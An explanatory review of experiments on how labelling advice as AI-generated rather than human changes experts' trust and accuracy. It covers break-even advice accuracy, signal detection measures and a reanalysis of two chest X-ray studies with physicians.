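# Labelling advice as AI-generated: effects on the accuracy of expert decisions

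## What a source label is and how experiments isolate its effect

A source label is the statement shown with a piece of advice that names who or what produced it. Professionals see these labels more often now that software suggests diagnoses to physicians and marks to teachers, and the organisations that buy the software have to choose how to present its suggestions. Researchers study whether experts who read "AI" above a suggestion decide differently from those who read a colleague's name above the same suggestion, and whether their decisions are better or worse as a result.

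In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed physicians chest X-rays, each with a proposed diagnosis. They told some physicians that the diagnosis came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as having a record on par with experts in the field, and used the same wording for the diagnoses in both groups. If the two groups decide differently, the difference is a source-label effect, caused by the label alone because the content is the same.

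### The identical-advice design

To measure a label's effect, researchers keep the advice the same for every group. They choose cases with a known right answer and prepare advice for each that is right, wrong or a mixture. Gaube and colleagues, for example, gave every physician six cases with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. A computer then randomly assigns each participant a label. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) ran this design with more than 1,100 online workers. They changed only the stated source and a small icon of a person or a computer, and told both groups that the advice was 80% accurate. After the participants decide, the researchers compare the groups. Because the labels were assigned randomly, the groups should not differ systematically in skill or in their opinions about technology.

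In many experiments, the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Psychologists call this the judge–advisor paradigm. Researchers can compare the two answers to see how far the advice moved the participant. Gaube and colleagues instead showed physicians the advice together with the X-ray, which is closer to reviewing a case that someone else has already read.

The more familiar kind of experiment compares experts who have AI help with experts who have none. It answers a practical question, whether the help is worth having, but its result mixes the value of the information with the reaction to its source. The mixture is easy to write down:

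(accuracy with AI-labelled advice − accuracy without advice) = (accuracy with human-labelled advice − accuracy without advice) + (accuracy with AI-labelled advice − accuracy with human-labelled advice)

The last bracket is the source-label effect on accuracy, which a comparison with and without AI doesn't isolate. In one of Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks, lay participants assigned paintings to art periods and got about 66% right on their own. Their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points after advice labelled as AI and by 7.1 points when the advice was labelled as human. The advice therefore added about 7 points under either label, and labelling it as AI rather than human added the other 4.7.

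Gaube and colleagues compared two labels, rather than advice with no advice, partly because checking a suggested diagnosis is a different task from making one unaided. Removing the advice would therefore change the physician's task as well as the source of help. Physicians also often ask colleagues for opinions, so human advice is a realistic alternative to AI advice.

The effect of a source label is always measured relative to another label, which varies between experiments. An "experienced radiologist" is a more demanding comparison than an anonymous fellow participant. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared an AI prediction with a urine dipstick test of the same stated accuracy, so their results concern a new tool against a familiar one and are little evidence of whether physicians prefer people to machines. An experiment with only two labels also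 cannot show which label caused a difference, because "AI" may have put people off or "Dr. Johnson" may have reassured them. Separating those possibilities requires a group that sees no label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment on financial advice, has such a group, alongside one with correct labels and one with deliberately wrong labels.

### What researchers measure

Final accuracy matters most for patients and students, and its definition depends on the task. For a diagnosis, it is the share of cases the physician gets right. For a school mark, it can be the distance from a fair mark. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) measures the absolute difference between the teacher's mark and the fair mark, so a smaller number means a more accurate teacher.

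The simplest measure of deference is agreement, meaning how often people's final answer matches the advice, whether or not the advice is right. Accuracy can be nearly the same measurement. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues counted physicians as correct if they agreed with an accurate diagnosis or disagreed with an inaccurate one. A physician who rejected the wrong diagnosis and then wrote down a different wrong one was therefore counted as correct. Their accuracy figure for cases with inaccurate advice is best read as the rate at which physicians rejected bad advice.

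Where the answer is a number or a position on a scale, researchers can record partial movement as well. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

An advice weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 (or 100%) means that the person adopted it in full. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then showed everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. Participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when they believed it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 with a weight of 0.45, but only to 149 with a weight of 0.30. The man weighed 164 pounds, so in this example the larger adjustment gave the more accurate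 estimate.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close, because the denominator is then tiny. Logg and colleagues set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. In the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants marked their confidence on a slider between two answers. The researchers allowed magnitudes up to 5, because someone who combines the advice with their own knowledge can end up closer to one end of the slider than the advice was.

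An average weight also doesn't show how many people moved. A group average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way, or that four people in ten adopted the advice and six ignored it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore measured separately how often participants moved and how far they went when they did. On the painting task, the AI label raised the frequency of movement from 46.0% to 52.3% of responses but hardly changed the distance moved. How far people move also depends on what they already believe. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs before and after an AI recommendation (the "DGP" is the data-generating process behind the recommendation). People barely moved when the recommendation confirmed a belief they already held firmly, and moved most when it contradicted one. All the recommendations came from an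 AI, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a label, but its results are a reason not to read a single average weight as a fixed level of trust.

The remaining outcomes are opinions. Gaube and colleagues asked physicians how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source and whether they would consult it again, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and combined the answers into a rating of advice quality. They asked separately about confidence in the final diagnosis. Some experiments measure only opinions. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found that participants rated medical advice as more reliable and more empathic when they believed that a human had written it, but equally comprehensible either way. Participants did not have to act on the advice, so the experiment does not show whether the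 label would have changed a decision.

A physician's rating of advice is a weak basis for inferring their diagnosis. A small shift in opinion can change a rating, but a diagnosis changes only when doubt is strong enough to make the physician choose another answer. A rating question such as "Would you consult this source in the future?" also concerns the source in general, while the diagnosis concerns one X-ray, on which the physician may simply see what the advice describes. Gaube and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why ratings and decisions did not match in their study. The difference in ratings may have been too small to matter, the ratings may not have reflected real attitudes, or physicians may have answered in the way they thought proper. Their data do not show which explanation is correct.

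### Who sees which label, and whether it is true

In a between-subjects experiment each participant sees only one label, while in a within-subjects experiment each participant sees both, on different cases, and serves as their own comparison. A within-subjects experiment needs fewer people, which helps when the participants are busy specialists, but it reveals the purpose of the experiment. Gaube and colleagues showed each physician only one source label because they feared that physicians who saw both would deliberately adjust their ratings to fit their existing attitudes to AI.

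It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In a related test, Logg and colleagues had 52 participants choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. Separate groups that each received advice from only one source showed the same preference. However, the task required no professional expertise and had little at stake, and professionals with views about AI to defend might respond differently.

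Most of these experiments also involve deception, because when two groups read different labels on the same advice, at least one label is normally false. Human experts wrote all the advice in the 2021 X-ray experiment, including the part attributed to CHEST-AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues built their lay advice from the average answers of about 50 people and told half the participants that it came from an AI. In a smaller experiment with 37 dermatologists, they did the reverse, training a real image model and presenting its output to one group as human advice.

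Two of the experiments avoid false labels. Logg and colleagues used averages of many people's estimates, which can truthfully be described as either the opinion of a crowd or the output of a very simple algorithm. Huang and colleagues openly asked physicians to assume that a hypothetical AI tool existed and had clinical approval. Both designs are less realistic as a result, because a crowd average is not much like a diagnostic system, and physicians may treat an imagined tool differently from a real one.

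A label can also fail because people do not take it in. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacious arguments, 82.2% of participants correctly identified the stated source when asked. The figure was 86.4% for a plain AI label and 67.3% for "AI with human assistance". If people who miss a label respond as they would have without it, the measured effect understates the effect on those who read it.

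### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The field's terms come from two papers that seemed to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the first, "algorithm aversion". In five studies, participants forecast real outcomes, such as how well business students had performed, and then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, because they lost confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing mistakes.

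Four years later Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency and named it algorithm appreciation. Besides the weight-guessing task, they asked people to predict the chart positions of songs and how attractive one stranger would find another. In all three tasks, lay participants gave the same number more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction task. The researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 12 points less.

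The findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues measured a choice between forecasters, and their main finding was about what happens after people see a model err. Logg and colleagues measured how much weight people gave identical advice from sources with no visible record. They pointed out that participants in the 2015 studies who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. They also argued that people's excessive faith in their own judgement had inflated the apparent aversion, and found that 88% chose an algorithm over another participant's estimate but only 66% chose it over their own. Excessive faith in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the aversion, since one of the 2015 studies offered another person's forecasts and participants were still put off the model after watching it perform. The more important difference seems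 to be what people had seen of the algorithm's mistakes.

Algorithm aversion now mostly means giving advice less weight because its label names an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Later reviews treat both as dependent on circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from experiments with consumers and found a modest average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the label and the domain and was often an artefact of research method. According to MIT Sloan, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, links appreciation to tasks where people consider AI more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment.

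### What "paradoxical" means here

Neither aversion nor appreciation refers to accuracy. When a suggestion is wrong, someone averse to algorithms who ignores it does better than someone appreciative who adopts it. The same label can therefore raise accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another, which makes some results in this literature look paradoxical. In the experiment that Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians as a whole diagnosed more accurately under the AI label. Goulas and colleagues found that when the advice was an unfairly low mark, teachers ended 22% further from the fair mark under the AI label.

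The word also applies when a label lowers people's ratings of the advice but leaves their deference unchanged or even increases it. The radiologists in the 2021 X-ray experiment rated the AI-labelled advice lower but diagnosed about as accurately with it. The Greek teachers whom Goulas and colleagues studied rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, yet corrected less of its undeserved harshness.

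## How the same label can raise or lower accuracy

Because deference helps when advice is right and harms when it is wrong, the overall effect of a label that changes deference depends on how often the advice is right. Let q be the share of cases in which the advice is correct, a_c the expert's accuracy in those cases, and a_w the expert's accuracy in the cases where the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy is the weighted average:

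A = q·a_c + (1 − q)·a_w

In an identical-advice experiment q is the same for both groups, so the label can change accuracy only through a_c and a_w. If Δ stands for the value under the AI label minus the value under the human label, then

ΔA = q·Δa_c + (1 − q)·Δa_w

When the AI label makes experts defer more, they accept more of both the right and the wrong advice. Their accuracy therefore normally rises on cases where the advice is right (Δa_c > 0) and falls on cases where it is wrong (Δa_w < 0). Whether overall accuracy rises or falls (the sign of ΔA) then depends on q, the share of cases where the advice is right.

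### The break-even advice accuracy

At some value of q the gains and losses cancel. Setting ΔA to zero and collecting the terms in q gives

q·(Δa_c − Δa_w) = −Δa_w

q* = −Δa_w / (Δa_c − Δa_w)

This is the break-even advice accuracy. Above it, a label that increases deference improves overall accuracy, and below it the same label does harm.

In this invented example, physicians who see a human label are right in 90% of cases with correct advice and 50% of cases with wrong advice. With an AI label, the figures are 94% and 38%. The AI label therefore raises accuracy by 4 points when the advice is correct and lowers it by 12 points when the advice is wrong, so the break-even share of correct advice is q* = 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.75.

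| Share of advice that is correct | Accuracy, human label | Accuracy, AI label | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | 88.4% | +2.4 points |
| 75% | 80.0% | 80.0% | none |
| 60% | 74.0% | 71.6% | −2.4 points |

Two research teams could show the same physicians the same label and reach opposite conclusions about its effect on accuracy if 90% of the advice was correct in one study and 60% in the other. A team that made 75% of the advice correct would report no effect on accuracy, even though the label had changed decisions both when the advice was correct and when it was incorrect.

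The loss in the example is three times the gain because a good expert has few errors for the advice to correct and many right answers for it to spoil. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model that makes this precise. They assume that people form their own opinion, keep it if the advice agrees, and otherwise choose between the two. Let p be the expert's accuracy without advice, h the share of right advice that the expert adopts after first disagreeing with it, and f the share of wrong advice that the expert adopts after first disagreeing with it. In this model

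a_c = p + (1 − p)·h

a_w = p·(1 − f)

The invented physicians fit the model if p is 0.75 and the AI label raises h from 0.60 to 0.76 and f from 0.33 to 0.49. They then defer to the advice 16 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. But they are wrong on their own in only a quarter of cases, so the extra deference corrects 4% of answers when the advice is right (0.25 × 0.16) and makes 12% wrong when the advice is wrong (0.75 × 0.16).

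When a label raises h and f by the same amount, the break-even equals p, the expert's own accuracy, so deferring more often improves accuracy if the adviser is more accurate than the expert. Berger and colleagues treat human and AI errors as independent for simplicity, but the conclusion holds without that assumption, because the cases where only the adviser is right outnumber the cases where only the expert is right exactly when the adviser is more accurate overall. The same label on the same product could therefore help emergency physicians and harm radiologists, because radiologists start with more correct answers that they might abandon.

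A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong is at the other extreme. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for this person's expected accuracy in a task with two possible answers. If a share q of the advice is correct and the person accepts a share D of it regardless of quality, their expected accuracy is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·D. With advice that is 70% correct, accepting half of it gives 50% accuracy and accepting 70% of it gives 58%. More deference helps as long as the advice is right more than half the time, because the person's own judgement is no better than chance.

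In real tasks, the AI is sometimes more accurate than the people it advises and sometimes less. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets in which people had received AI advice. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone, against 87% for the AI, so accepting more advice would by itself have raised their accuracy. In another, people judging whether book reviews were positive scored 88% alone, against 84% for the AI, so accepting more advice indiscriminately would not have helped.

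In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians' initial diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 image assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these cases and were right in 379 of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. The AI was therefore right in at least 379 of the 499 disagreements, and a label that made these clinicians more sceptical would probably have lowered their accuracy. The counts also show a small gap in Berger and colleagues' model, because clinicians abandoned 46 initially correct diagnoses, 33 of which matched the AI's.

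### Which combinations improve accuracy

A label can also make experts defer less to the advice, as one would expect from algorithm aversion. The table shows the four combinations. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means discounting correct advice.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The label raises deference** | Accuracy rises, with less under-reliance | Accuracy falls, with more over-reliance |
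| **The label lowers deference** | Accuracy falls, with more under-reliance | Accuracy rises, with less over-reliance |

Accuracy improves when experts defer more to right advice or less to wrong advice. A label that lowers deference has the same break-even formula as one that raises it, but the opposite effect, so it improves accuracy below q* and reduces it above q*. Aversion to AI-labelled advice therefore protects patients when the system is poor, but costs them part of the benefit when the system is good.

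The label has no effect on an expert's answer when the expert would have given the advised answer anyway, so *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts reliance only when a person's first decision differs from the advice. Experiments that show the advice together with the case, as the X-ray experiments did, have no first decision to compare with the advice. The physicians who agreed with the advice therefore include both those it persuaded and those who reached the same answer themselves.

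### When errors differ in cost

Accuracy counts every error equally, but missing a collapsed lung is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Suppose that accepting wrong advice costs k times as much as rejecting right advice. The losses in the formula then carry the weight k:

q* = −k·Δa_w / (Δa_c − k·Δa_w)

With k = 3, the invented example gives 0.36 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.90. The AI label had seemed to add 2.4 points for a system that is right nine times in ten, but its benefits and harms now cancel out. In practice, the harm depends on what the advice got wrong, so a hospital would want separate figures for advice that misses disease and advice that reports disease where there is none.

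Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, also measure decisions by their payoffs. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and must choose between the person's own answer and the AI's. They divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. On this view, accepting some wrong advice doesn't prove excessive deference, because someone who has a very accurate adviser but can't tell which suggestions are wrong does best to accept them all.

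### Deference and discrimination

So far the label has changed how much advice experts follow. Ideally it would make them better at choosing which advice to follow. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two changes.

A radiologist who is given a suggested diagnosis can check how well it fits the X-ray. Right suggestions tend to look more convincing than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap because some wrong diagnoses look more plausible than some right ones. The radiologist accepts any suggestion that looks convincing enough, and the threshold for accepting is called the decision criterion. Lowering it means accepting more advice, both right and wrong. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are in how convincing they look, which limits how well any criterion can separate them.

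Deference depends largely on the criterion, and discrimination is sensitivity. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who have to catch an AI's errors, and Berger and colleagues applied it to advice with the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

criterion: c = −½·[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. c is positive when the person tends to reject advice and negative when they tend to accept it. For the invented physicians, the AI label lowers c from 0.09 to −0.34 but only raises d′ from 0.68 to 0.72, so they become more willing to accept advice but hardly any better at judging it.

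If sensitivity stays the same, moving the criterion raises or lowers h and f together. A rise in h improves a_c and a rise in f reduces a_w, so changing the criterion alone always improves one and reduces the other. For both to improve, experts must accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, which requires greater sensitivity. But greater sensitivity doesn't guarantee that both improve, because experts who have become better judges of advice but also far more trusting may still accept more wrong advice than before.

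In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right, and abandoned their own correct answer in 20% of cases when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were cautious about accepting advice and had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Clinicians differ widely in both respects. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, reports that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but followed little of either.

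Some direct evidence suggests that cues attached to a decision tend to move the criterion. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated on a seven-point scale whether two photographs showed the same person. With each pair, some volunteers also saw a verdict, "same person" or "different people", attributed either to a human or to a computer. The verdict shifted their ratings by a full step, but they distinguished matching from non-matching faces as well as the volunteers who saw no verdict. The stated source made no difference, even though the volunteers reported more trust in computers than in people for this task. The criterion here was for calling two faces a match rather than for accepting advice, and the volunteers weren't specialists. Still, the experiment shows that people can yield to a suggestion without looking less carefully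 at the evidence.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a cue that seems more informative than a label. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could also see the AI's separate conclusion from each source. They followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, although the AI was, by design, right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. Participants became no better at spotting its errors.

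### Why the mixture of advice limits what an experiment can show

Overall accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two changes has taken place. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI that is right in 70 cases out of 100. One group of people is far too suspicious of the AI. They follow it in only 30 cases, all of them correct, and reject 40 correct recommendations along with all 30 errors. Another group follows it in 90 cases, including all 30 errors, and rejects 10 correct recommendations. Both groups make 60 correct decisions.

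To separate the changes, a researcher must measure both a_c and a_w, which requires some cases with right advice and some with wrong advice. Suppose a researcher tests the invented physicians with correct advice only and finds that the AI label raises their accuracy from 90% to 94%. The label may have made them more deferential, in which case their accuracy with wrong advice would fall from 50% to 38%. Or it may have made them more discriminating, and their accuracy with wrong advice might rise to 60%, for example. The data from this test would be the same either way. But if the system is right 60% of the time, the label would lower overall accuracy by 2.4 points in the first case and raise it by 6.4 in the second.

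An experiment that gives experts only wrong advice also can't show how the label affects overall accuracy. If the label makes experts accept more errors, they may have become more deferential in general or worse at judging advice, and the experiment can't show whether they would also accept more correct advice.

The main experiments with experts each fixed q at a single value, which was 0.75 in the 2021 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 1 in their 2023 experiment and 0 in the experiment with Greek teachers. Only the 2021 experiment can therefore show how a label affects both a_c and a_w, and its result for a_w is less certain because each physician saw just two cases with wrong advice. The gain from the 2023 experiment can't be combined with the loss from the teacher experiment, because the break-even formula requires both changes for the same people doing the same task, and an error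 in a school mark isn't on the same scale as a wrong diagnosis.

The choice of q may also change the behaviour the experiment measures. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people soon follow a reliable system too much and an unreliable one too little. Partly for this reason, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians only correct advice in their 2023 experiment. They feared that, with just eight cases, a few errors might persuade physicians that the adviser was incompetent and lead them to dismiss its other advice. They therefore measured a_c with an adviser that made no mistakes, and the same physicians might accept correct advice less often from a system that errs one time in ten. A hospital that wants to estimate a label's effect on its own staff would need values of a_c and a_w measured with advice about as accurate as its system's.

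## Two chest X-ray experiments with physicians

The two X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues used the same cases and two source labels, but their results seem to conflict. The AI label had no significant effect on accuracy in 2021 but raised it in 2023, and radiologists rated AI-labelled advice lower only in 2021.

### The 2021 experiment

Gaube and colleagues recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine by emailing hospitals in the United States and Canada. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them, so they are the non-task experts. Most participants were early in their careers, and 72% were between 25 and 34 years old.

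Each physician diagnosed eight patients in about 10 to 15 minutes. For each patient, they saw a short clinical history, an X-ray that they could enlarge and adjust, a written set of findings and a proposed diagnosis. The experts who wrote the advice invented findings to support each wrong diagnosis. Six other radiologists checked that both the right and the wrong advice were plausible. Two of the eight patients, chosen at random for each physician, came with wrong advice. Because the same X-ray came with wrong advice for some physicians and right advice for others, differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain the effect of wrong advice.

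Both labels described a diagnostic record "on par with experts in the field", so the experiment shows how physicians respond to an AI that they are told matches a specialist. They might respond differently to one with a better, worse or unknown record. The human label also meant something different to each group, because Dr. Johnson was a peer to the radiologists and a specialist to the other physicians.

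### Lower ratings without lower accuracy

Radiologists rated correct advice 0.53 points lower on the seven-point scale when it carried the AI label (p = 0.001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the label had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Internal and emergency physicians rated AI-labelled advice 0.22 points lower, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.165). The label did not significantly affect accuracy in either group.

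Whether the advice was right mattered far more. Radiologists were 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were 38 points more accurate. Gaube and colleagues also reported the shares of physicians who always followed wrong advice and who never did. Each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so these shares are enough to calculate the averages in the last two rows of the table.

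| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Never followed the wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
| Followed it in one case of two | 44% | 41% |
| Always followed it | 28% | 42% |
| Average accuracy with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Average accuracy with right advice | 90% | 75% |

The advice itself must have caused most of this gap. Any disagreement with a wrong diagnosis counted as correct, so physicians who ignored the advice would have scored at least as well on cases with wrong advice as on cases with correct advice. But the experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from correct advice helping physicians and how much from wrong advice misleading them.

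Six of the eight suggestions were right, so the averages imply an overall accuracy of about 80% for radiologists and 66% for internal and emergency physicians. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The internal and emergency physicians scored lower because they rejected a quarter of the right diagnoses and accepted most of the wrong ones.

Gaube and colleagues concluded that physicians with less expertise were especially inclined to agree with advice. These physicians did accept more of the wrong advice than radiologists did (62% against 50%), but they accepted less of the right advice. Across all eight cases, they agreed with about 72% of suggestions, while radiologists agreed with about 80%. The main difference between the groups was that radiologists were much better at judging when to accept advice.

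Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tips of the lungs. None of physicians' experience, knowledge of AI, attitude to AI or belief in professional autonomy significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

They think the proposed diagnosis acted as an anchor, and that physicians then looked for signs that confirmed it. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a short account of the experiment, they add that physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it. Software that shows its diagnosis first removes both safeguards. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment cannot test it because no participant diagnosed an X-ray before seeing the advice.

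### Which way the 2021 label effects pointed

A difference that is not significant can still be informative if its direction is clear. Readers have to work out the direction here, because the published tables list the coefficients but not which category the researchers coded as 0 and which as 1.

In the model of ratings, the radiologists' coefficients are −1.00 for advice accuracy and +0.53 for source. Radiologists rated wrong advice lower and human-labelled advice higher, so wrong advice and the human label must each be coded as 1. In the model of diagnostic accuracy, the coefficient for advice accuracy is +2.39, although physicians did much worse with wrong advice. Either the researchers reversed the coding, so that 1 means right advice, or this model predicts errors instead of correct answers.

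The standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is, support the second possibility. Each physician saw three times as many cases with right advice as with wrong advice, so the standard error of the label's effect is usually smaller for right advice. For the internal and emergency physicians, a rough calculation from the accuracy figures above gives a standard error of 0.17 with right advice and 0.26 with wrong advice. The published standard error is 0.18, so the source coefficient almost certainly describes cases with right advice. This means that the model predicts errors and that 0 stands for right advice, as in the model of ratings.

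If 1 also still stands for the human label, the coefficients translate as follows.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Source coefficient (right advice) | 0.32 (p = 0.183) | 0.31 (p = 0.081) |
| Source coefficient plus interaction (wrong advice) | 0.32 − 0.29 = 0.03 | 0.31 − 0.51 = −0.20 |
| Odds of accepting right advice, AI label relative to human label | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
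| Odds of rejecting wrong advice, AI label relative to human label | × 1.0 | × 0.8 |

The interaction term allows the label's effect to differ between right and wrong advice. On this reading, physicians in both groups accepted more right advice under the AI label, and the internal and emergency physicians also accepted more wrong advice. This pattern is consistent with the label increasing deference. If the researchers had instead reversed the coding of the source between the two models, every effect would be in the opposite direction.

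Combining the two groups' estimates for right advice gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, with a p-value of about 0.03. This is only a hint that the label mattered, because the calculation was done after the fact from rounded figures, and the researchers had committed in advance to analysing the groups separately. But it does show that the 2021 result is weak evidence that labels make no difference. The estimates for wrong advice are far too uncertain to yield a break-even advice accuracy.

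### The 2023 experiment

Two years later, Gaube and colleagues collected new data from 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians, and asked earlier participants not to take part again. They kept the eight cases and the wording of both labels but gave only correct advice. They also added arrows pointing to the area of the X-ray that had determined the diagnosis. Each physician saw four cases with arrows and four without.

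The analysis covers six of the cases. It excludes one because the patient's X-ray was normal, so there was nothing for an arrow to mark, and another because a technical fault removed the arrows. That left 1,332 diagnoses by 222 physicians.

The odds ratio for a correct diagnosis was 2.10 with the AI label (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 3.59, p = 0.007) and 2.30 with arrows. Odds are the number of right diagnoses for each wrong one. If physicians made six right diagnoses for each wrong one, an odds ratio of 2.10 would raise that to almost 13, and their accuracy would rise from 86% to 93%.

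The simple differences between labels are smaller and less certain. Internal and emergency physicians were 4.22 percentage points more accurate under the AI label (p = 0.129), and radiologists were 3.15 points more accurate (p = 0.155). Each comparison uses only about half of the physicians and averages over X-rays with and without arrows. Both differences are therefore compatible with the overall result, but the evidence that either group benefits on its own is weak.

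The experiment also does not show that the label helped one group more than the other. Gaube and colleagues emphasise the benefit to non-task experts because arrows significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians (by 5.66 points, p = 0.042) but not that of radiologists (by 3.41 points, p = 0.120). However, effects of the same size can easily be significant in one group and not in the other. The statistical model has no term to test whether the label or the arrows worked differently in the two groups.

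The researchers suggest that radiologists had little room to improve because they were already right in about nine out of ten cases. Arrows helped them more on the hardest case, which supports this explanation for the arrows. The label made little difference to radiologists on any case. Internal and emergency physicians did slightly better on five of the six cases when the advice was labelled as coming from AI.

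### The odds ratio of 2.10 applies to X-rays without arrows

The model includes an interaction between the label and the arrows, with an odds ratio of 0.57. This changes the meaning of the other figures. The 2.10 is the label's effect when there are no arrows, and the effect with arrows is 2.10 × 0.57, or about 1.2. The coefficients can be turned into estimated accuracies for a physician at the start of their career, with average views about AI, on a case of average difficulty:

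| | Human label | AI label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal or emergency physician, no arrows | 85.4% | 92.5% | +7.1 points |
| Internal or emergency physician, arrows | 93.1% | 94.2% | +1.1 points |
| Radiologist, no arrows | 92.8% | 96.4% | +3.6 points |
| Radiologist, arrows | 96.7% | 97.3% | +0.6 points |

These estimates are higher than the observed averages because they describe a typical physician and a typical case, so the hardest cases and the weakest readers don't lower them. In the experiment, internal and emergency physicians with arrows and the AI label were right in 86.8% of cases, and radiologists in 94.6%.

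Gaube and colleagues stress that this combination produced the highest accuracy in both groups. According to their model, though, the arrows alone produced most of the improvement, and the label added little to it. The researchers chose arrows because existing diagnostic software typically marks images this way, so the ratio of 1.2 is a better guide than 2.10 to the label's effect in such software.

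The interaction is not significant (p = 0.139), so the label's effect may be the same with and without arrows. In that case, the best single estimate would be about 1.6, between the two figures. Either way, 2.10 is not the average effect of labelling the advice as AI-generated.

### When all the advice is right, deference looks like skill

In 2023 Gaube and colleagues again scored accuracy by whether physicians agreed with the suggestions, but this time every suggestion was correct. A physician who accepted them all without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%, compared with 75% in 2021. The odds ratio of 2.10 therefore shows that physicians agreed more often with AI-labelled advice, but not whether they read the X-rays better.

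The researchers accept that physicians relied heavily on the advice and suspect that these physicians would have accepted wrong advice too. They point out that physicians in the two experiments were about equally accurate when they received correct advice without arrows (p = 0.09 for the difference), and infer that the 2023 participants would have made the same mistakes with wrong advice as those in 2021.

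This inference is weak, because acceptance of right advice doesn't reliably predict acceptance of wrong advice. In the 2021 experiment, radiologists accepted more of the right advice than the other physicians did and less of the wrong advice. The suspicion may still be correct, and the probable direction of the 2021 label effects gives it some support, at least for internal and emergency physicians. A direct test would have to repeat the 2023 experiment with some wrong suggestions, including arrows that point to the wrong place.

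### Why ratings of AI-labelled advice differed between the experiments

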